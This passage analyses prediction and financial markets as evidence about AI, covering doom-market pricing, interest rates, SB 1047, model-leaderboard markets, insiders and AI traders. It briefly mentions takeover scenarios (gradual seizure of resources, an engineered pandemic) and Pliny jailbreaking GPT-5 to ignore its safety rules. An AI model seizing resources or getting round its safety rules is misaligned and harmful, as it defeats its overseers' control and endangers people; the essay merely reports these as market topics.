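Mowshowitz added that a trader in this market, as in others like it, must ask what the currency is worth and "in which worlds you can usefully spend it". If the team fails and admits it, mana keeps its value. If the team really succeeds, superintelligence may make people so rich that extra mana hardly matters. If the team wrongly believes it has succeeded, the winners may have little time to spend their profit. YES therefore pays out mostly in worlds where mana is worth less, which pushes its price below the probability traders actually assign. Traders who reasoned this way in July 2023 would have put the chance of YES above the market price of 15%.

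The effect is much stronger in a market on extinction itself. The following formula is an illustration and not Mowshowitz's own. Let *p* be a trader's probability of doom and *d* the value of a unit of money in the doomed world, compared with 1 in the surviving world. In practice *d* is above zero only if the market pays out some time before the end. A trader who buys a YES share at price *q* gains 1 − *q* if doom comes and loses *q* if it doesn't. They are indifferent when

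*p* × *d* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *q*,

which gives

*q* = *pd* / (*pd* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* = 20% and *d* = 0.1, *q* is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, so someone who thinks the chance of doom is 20% would refuse to pay 3% for YES. If *p* = 50% and *d* = 3, *q* is 75%, which matches the Augur market on Ether.

A reader can't infer a belief from a price without knowing *d*. If *d* is 1, a price of 2.4% means a 2.4% chance of doom. If *d* is 0.1, it means 20%, and if *d* is 0.01, it means 71%. If doom would kill everyone who bet on it, *d* is zero and so is the price, whatever anyone believes.

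Manifold users trade in such markets anyway. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several, including one on how AI would kill everyone if it did. The leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, and an engineered pandemic came second. A commenter pointed out that many of these markets are in effect polls in which people with more mana get more votes. Another user had opened a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly. *AI Doom Markets* also lists questions that living people could settle, such as whether countries will agree to a moratorium on advanced AI by the end of 2033. Prices on those questions are easier to interpret, but someone still has to work out how a moratorium would change the risk.

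Two people can avoid the payoff problem by betting privately. The one who expects doom takes the money now and pays back more later if the world survives. This is effectively a loan, so someone who receives $100 today and owes $200 in ten years is borrowing at about 7% a year, and has no reason to accept if a bank charges 5%. They also gain nothing by setting the money aside for repayment, and if they spend it, the other person may never get paid.

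### Do calm financial markets count against AI risk?

Ordinary investors have far more at stake than Manifold users, and some economists think their behaviour is evidence against imminent catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, looked at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be much richer soon. Either belief should make borrowing more expensive. In the standard textbook model the real rate is roughly

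*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*,

where *ρ* is impatience, *m* the yearly chance of death, *g* the growth rate of consumption and *γ* a measure of how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about five percentage points. If *γ* is 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 20% adds eighteen.

Actual rates were far lower than that. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on markets crashing before a catastrophe, and because good and bad outcomes would both raise rates.

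Mowshowitz chose the second possibility, replying that there was "no one in the market to price this in". The few investors who believed in transformative AI had better trades available than a bet on future interest rates. Mowshowitz did accept that it made sense to avoid investments that would suffer if rates rose and to lock in cheap loans. A bet on rates makes money only once other people change their minds. If they do so too late, the investor will be dead or so rich that the profit doesn't matter. A professional who makes the bet may also lose their job if it does badly before then. This explains why a correct belief could fail to move rates, but only if most investors stay unconvinced until very late.

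A rise in interest rates would also be hard to interpret. In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Patterson and Mallaby discuss a bond sell-off that the American Treasury secretary blamed on AI companies' borrowing. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if no lender has considered the risk of extinction.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who say AI may kill everyone should be betting against the stock market, and that hardly any of them are. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he suggested that they could profit from early signs of trouble and give the money to the poor in Somalia before the end. The journalist Tom Chivers objected that AI would most likely boost the economy, which makes betting against stocks a terrible idea, and that the bet would be pointless if AI killed everyone.

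Cowen's reply in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) is the best version of the argument. He says worriers can keep their shares and spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money put options, which pay only if prices fall a long way. They don't need to borrow money and can lose only what they spend on the options. Cowen thinks most bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the options would pay off before everyone died. He suggests that people who still refuse may not really believe their own predictions.

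Whether the options are worth buying depends on the same *d* as before. Take an invented option that costs $1 a year and pays $50 in a crash, with a 1.5% yearly chance of an ordinary crash. Ordinary crashes make the option worth $0.75 a year to the buyer, $0.25 less than it costs. For a worrier who sees a 2% yearly chance of AI catastrophe, it is worth another $1 × *w* × *d*, where *w* is the share of catastrophes that cause a crash early enough to collect. The option is worth buying if *w* × *d* is at least 0.25. If money keeps its full value during the crash, it is enough for a quarter of catastrophes to cause such an early crash. If money keeps a tenth of its value, the option is a bad buy even if every catastrophe does. Cowen is right that many worriers should at least do this calculation, but refusing to buy can reflect a low *w* or *d* as easily as a low probability of doom.

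Cowen thinks a low *w* is implausible. Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) responds to the claim that AIs will control all infrastructure before humans start to worry. Cowen points out that the person making the claim is already worried, and argues that investors will notice too if cyberattacks and other incidents pile up. He also asks why the worrier is so confident if the evidence will never persuade anyone else. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects a series of visible disasters.

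This argument applies less well to the false success that Mowshowitz feared in 2023, in which OpenAI's plan could look as if it was working "right up until the moment it is too late". If a leading company announced that it had solved alignment and its tests seemed to confirm this, share prices would probably rise. The put options would expire worthless, and the market on the team's own verdict would resolve YES.

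## Markets on model releases, AI companies and AI law

In the newsletter, Mowshowitz also quotes prices as evidence about the news. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on a Friday afternoon, and by Monday Mowshowitz had published *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*. It reported that shares in Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had fallen 1% after the news and were back at roughly their old value on Monday morning. Neither Google's shares nor the wider market had moved much, and Mowshowitz commented, "All priced in."

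By then, however, Microsoft's chief executive had announced that Altman would join Microsoft, and 505 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to follow. Microsoft's shareholders might lose much of their investment in OpenAI but gain most of its staff. The steady share price could mean that they expected little change, or a large loss offset by a large gain. It therefore did not indicate whether OpenAI would survive. Mowshowitz reported talk that the company might fall apart within days.

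CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reported that traders on Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, gave Altman a 55% chance of returning as chief executive, up from 10% a day earlier. He was back within days. The jump doesn't show that either price was wrong. The board had just hired a new chief executive, and then most of the staff, including Sutskever, who had taken part in the firing, turned against the board.

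### The market Mowshowitz wrote on SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It would mainly have required developers who spend more than $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Mowshowitz supported the bill and created a Manifold market on it, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version with cash prizes.

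The market would resolve YES if the bill became law in a substantively similar form, but not if legislators had "gutted" it so badly that it did essentially nothing. Mowshowitz would extend the deadline if the session ran late. A similar bill under another number wouldn't count, because the edge cases seemed too messy to worry about.

The clause about gutting became relevant in August 2024, when legislators dropped a planned state agency, limited most pre-harm enforcement, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the changes had badly weakened the bill. In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz called the new version less beneficial but still highly useful, and more likely to pass. A trader who read the newsletter therefore knew that the judge wouldn't treat the amended bill as gutted.

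The deadline was less clear. The question was whether the bill would be law by the end of the legislative session. According to another user's market, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, the legislature usually adjourns on 31 August, and the governor then has until 30 September to sign or veto what it has passed. A strict reader might therefore have expected the market to resolve NO before Governor Gavin Newsom had decided. The ambiguity didn't affect the result, because Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and the market resolved NO the same day.

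By Mowshowitz's own conditions, the bill's fate was a difficult subject for a market. They had written in August that it would depend on Newsom alone, and that he wasn't saying what he would do. Outsiders could study the governor's ambitions and donors, but an aide who had heard his decision would know more than any of them.

### Was the veto obvious?

The bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket on 17 September, when Newsom said it might have a "chilling effect" on the industry. After the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, said those remarks had made the outcome obvious to everyone paying attention. He called the prediction markets "low-iq throughout" and suggested that there may not have been enough trading.

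Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* by asking why people who were so sure hadn't taken the "Free Money". Someone who bought NO at 80 cents on 17 September would have received a dollar twelve days later, a return of 25%. That is a good reply to anyone who claims certainty only after the fact. But Ball's complaint was partly that the market was thin, which limits how much a confident trader can buy before moving the price. The veto can't show who was right, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

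At one point before the veto, traders in the other Manifold market put the chance of a veto at 77%, of a signature at 17%, and of Newsom doing nothing at 6%. A bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law, so the total chance of the bill becoming law was 23%, close to Polymarket's 20%. The price for signing alone understated that 23% by about a quarter.

Some of the trading was emotional hedging. In the discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a Manifold trader gave a veto about a 60% chance but said their position was largely such a hedge, and that they would otherwise have made much smaller bets in the same direction. If enough supporters of a bill bet against it so that a veto brings them some consolation, the price of YES falls below the chance they actually give the bill.

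### Testing the law on Nvidia's shares

Mowshowitz combined Polymarket with stock prices to test whether SB 1047 threatened the AI industry. If it did, shares in AI companies should have risen when the bill became less likely to pass. Mowshowitz saw no substantial movement on 17 September and nothing major on Monday 30 September, the first trading day after the veto, and concluded that the bill couldn't have had a substantial effect on the industry.

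If the law would destroy a share *L* of Nvidia's value and investors think the chance of it passing is *p*, the share price is lower by about *p* × *L* than it would be without the bill. If *p* falls from 46% to 20%, the price should rise by roughly 0.26 × *L*, and the veto should add another 0.20 × *L*. A law that would cost Nvidia a third of its value should have produced rises of nearly 9% and nearly 7%, too large to miss. For a law that would cost it 5%, the rises should have been 1.3% and 1%, and Nvidia's shares often moved by more than that on an ordinary day.

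So the share-price test is strong evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would cripple American AI, but only weak evidence against a moderate cost. Nvidia was worth roughly $3 trillion at the time, so even 5% of its value was $150 billion. Mowshowitz overstated the evidence when he called the share prices "incompatible" with a substantial impact.

They took into account that a possible disruption at Spruce Pine, a source of quartz for making chips, may have affected prices on the Monday. They also considered that Google and Microsoft might benefit from a law that restricted only a few big companies, and that Meta's investors might welcome limits on its open models. Mowshowitz therefore relied mainly on Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them.

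The calculation also works only if investors held roughly the same beliefs as Polymarket's traders. If investors had agreed with Ball that a veto was certain, *p* would have been near zero just before the veto, and the veto would not have moved prices, however harmful the law. Mowshowitz used the Polymarket price to rule this out, so the reaction to the veto is only as informative as that market, which Ball considered too thin to trust. The quiet trading on 17 September is better evidence, because Newsom's remarks, which Ball thought had made the veto obvious, were news that day.

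Mowshowitz challenged critics to name a better test. One candidate is a pair of markets on Nvidia's share price, one that counts only if Newsom signs the bill and one that counts only if he vetoes it. The gap between the two prices would be an estimate of the law's effect that doesn't require a guess at *p*. But the first market would have been voided on 29 September, when Newsom vetoed the bill, and Mowshowitz had warned in 2018 that traders avoid markets likely to be voided.

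### Which company has the best model?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the operators of LMArena announced that it was first "across the board". LMArena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Polymarket used this leaderboard to resolve its market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August. Google's price in that market nevertheless rose after the release.

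Mowshowitz found the explanation in the market's rules, and wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, "Always read fine print". The leaderboard normally applies "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting that can win votes without making an answer better. The market used the scores without that adjustment, and Google would win a tie.

Under the market's settings, Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro could beat GPT-5 without changing, which was enough to explain the price move. A reader who saw only the price could have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better model, or that traders expected Google to release Gemini 3 before the deadline, as one person suggested in an online discussion.

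The choice of leaderboard mattered as much as its settings, because a market on the best model could have resolved differently if it had used another benchmark. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5 had come first on LMArena even though OpenAI had trained it to flatter users less, which presumably reduced its votes. GPT-5 also set a record of 24.8% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but it scored 9.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where xAI's Grok 4 scored 15.9%. The research group Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 above GPT-5 on a coding benchmark, by 63% to 59%.

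Mowshowitz still thought the price showed that GPT-5 had fallen short of expectations, because traders had expected it to lead even under the unfavourable settings and it didn't. It is sensible to compare the market before and after the release instead of treating the price level as a measure of quality. But this reading assumes that traders had read the rules before 7 August. If many of them noticed only afterwards that style control would be off, OpenAI's price would have fallen even if GPT-5 was as good as they had expected. Mowshowitz had good reason to consider this, having blamed many large personal losses on misread questions.

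Later that month, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz called GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Pro clearly the best models in their classes. He argued that people underrated them because of a bad launch and the name GPT-5, and worried that officials in Washington were now dismissing the possibility of very powerful AI. This is consistent with the earlier post, since a model can disappoint traders and still be the best available.

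Mowshowitz used share prices in the same argument, less convincingly. In January 2025, when many people panicked about China catching up, Mowshowitz thought investors had misunderstood r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When investors shrugged off GPT-5 that August, Mowshowitz wrote that the stock market "actually was smart this time" and called its reaction a hint. In both cases they judged the market by whether prices matched their own view of the models, so a match shouldn't have made them much more confident in that view.

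### A price that was slow to rise

Manifold also had a market on whether Pliny the Liberator would jailbreak GPT-5 on its launch day. Pliny is the pseudonym of someone known for getting new models to ignore their safety rules, usually very quickly. Mowshowitz had written a year earlier that someone sufficiently determined would succeed against any language model "100%" of the time, and so was surprised that traders took several hours to respond "obviously yes".

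Mowshowitz then admitted that during those hours it hadn't occurred to them that Pliny might be finding GPT-5 hard to break. OpenAI's own tests also suggested it was hard, with outside testers needing about eight hours of work for each potential jailbreak they reported. The market's deadline was also that evening, so even a jailbreak the next morning would have been too late for YES. Pliny was showing off jailbroken copies of GPT-5 a day later.

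One reader of the post took the delay as proof that Manifold's traders wait until the answer is known and then claim credit for it, but waiting earns little. Someone who buys YES at 60% before the jailbreak makes M40 for every M100 the shares pay out, while someone who waits until the price is 98% makes M2. Late traders can be right many times and make almost no profit, which is a reason to judge forecasters by their profits or scores instead of by how often they were right.

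Mowshowitz seems to have trusted prediction markets about as much in August 2025 as in the SB 1047 post a year earlier. Mowshowitz still treated an unexpected price as information and a reason to check the market's rules. In the jailbreak case, they concluded that the hesitant traders may have noticed something Mowshowitz had missed.

### Traders who know the answer

Traders on release markets risk betting against company staff with inside knowledge. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported that Polymarket gave a 75% chance of a release by 10 August, and that some people suspected insiders were behind large purchases from new accounts. They may have been right, since the release came on 7 August. But an attentive outsider could have made the same trade, because Altman had discussed the model on a podcast and on social media, and there had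 been leaks to the press.

Carefully worded rules don't remove the advantage of traders with inside information. In Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released by August 15?*, an open beta or an open waiting list would count as a release, but a closed beta would not. The model also had to be named GPT-5 or be a recognized successor to GPT-4. More than 1,100 traders produced $1 million in volume. Because the rules left little to dispute, most of the remaining uncertainty was about the release date, which OpenAI's staff could know in advance.

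A simplified example shows both what insiders add to a market and how they drive others away. Suppose the chance of a release is 50%, a fraction *s* of traders already know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. Insiders buy YES only when the answer is YES, so when someone buys, the chance of YES rises to (1 + *s*)/2. If one trader in five is an insider, someone offering to sell YES has to ask for 60% to break even, and someone offering to buy it can pay only 40%.

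An outsider whose research points to 57% now has no profitable trade, so the price never reflects their research. But each purchase raises the estimate, because the buyer may know the answer. The first raises it from 50% to 60%, and the second to about 69%. A run of such trades will bring the price close to the truth even if no outsider contributes. This is the best argument for tolerating insiders, and it works well for readers who only want to know the answer. However, someone has to take the other side of those trades. If everyone who arrives is an insider, the seller has to ask for 100% and trading stops.

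*A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement* describes a case that benefited readers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety prepared a public statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who knew about it traded on Manifold, and their trades revealed it before its release. Outsiders who bet against them lost only mana. The center lost some control over its announcement, which the market price did not reflect.

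Insiders don't always trade, though. OpenAI's board told Mira Murati, its choice as temporary chief executive, about Altman's dismissal the night before and gave Microsoft one minute's notice. Yet the price in a Manifold market that covered these events was steady until the day of the firing, when it collapsed. The market's chart, as embedded in Astral Codex Ten, seemed to show the price sliding since October, as if someone had known for weeks, but that was apparently a bug in the embedded chart.

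Some real-money markets forbid insiders to trade. Solflare's 2026 contract *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?* excludes anyone with material non-public information. If insiders comply, outsiders can trade with more confidence, but the price won't reflect what the best-informed people know. The contract is also easy to misread, because it resolves YES if OpenAI's chief executive changes at all, even to an interim one. A repeat of Altman's November 2023 removal would therefore count even if he returned within a week.

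### Empty markets and AI traders

Some quoted prices aren't based on any trades. One page for Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?*, a 2026 market, listed "Other" at 49% and three versions of Anthropic's Claude at 48%, 26% and 26%, each with a trading volume of $0. Only one answer can win, but these add up to 149%. If anyone could have traded at those prices, buying one NO share on each answer would have cost $2.51 and paid at least $3. Traders would soon have taken that guaranteed profit, so the percentages were probably placeholders from a nearly empty order book and not traders' estimates.

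Even busy markets now include traders who are better than most people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that a startup founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder's system beat the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The first result is almost sixteen doublings. The early doublings needed only a few dollars from careless traders in small markets, but the last one took about $1 million from other traders. Prices on a large real-money site were therefore wrong often enough, and by enough, to make that profit possible.

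As such systems trade more, they should correct many of these errors and make prices better evidence for people who only read them. People who trade against a better forecaster, though, are at much the same disadvantage as when they trade against an insider. The profits Mowshowitz made in 2023 by studying rules and judges may be among the first to disappear, because an AI can read the rules of every open market. When Google moved ahead on Polymarket in August 2025, one of Mowshowitz's readers asked GPT-5-Thinking why, and it immediately identified the style-control setting.
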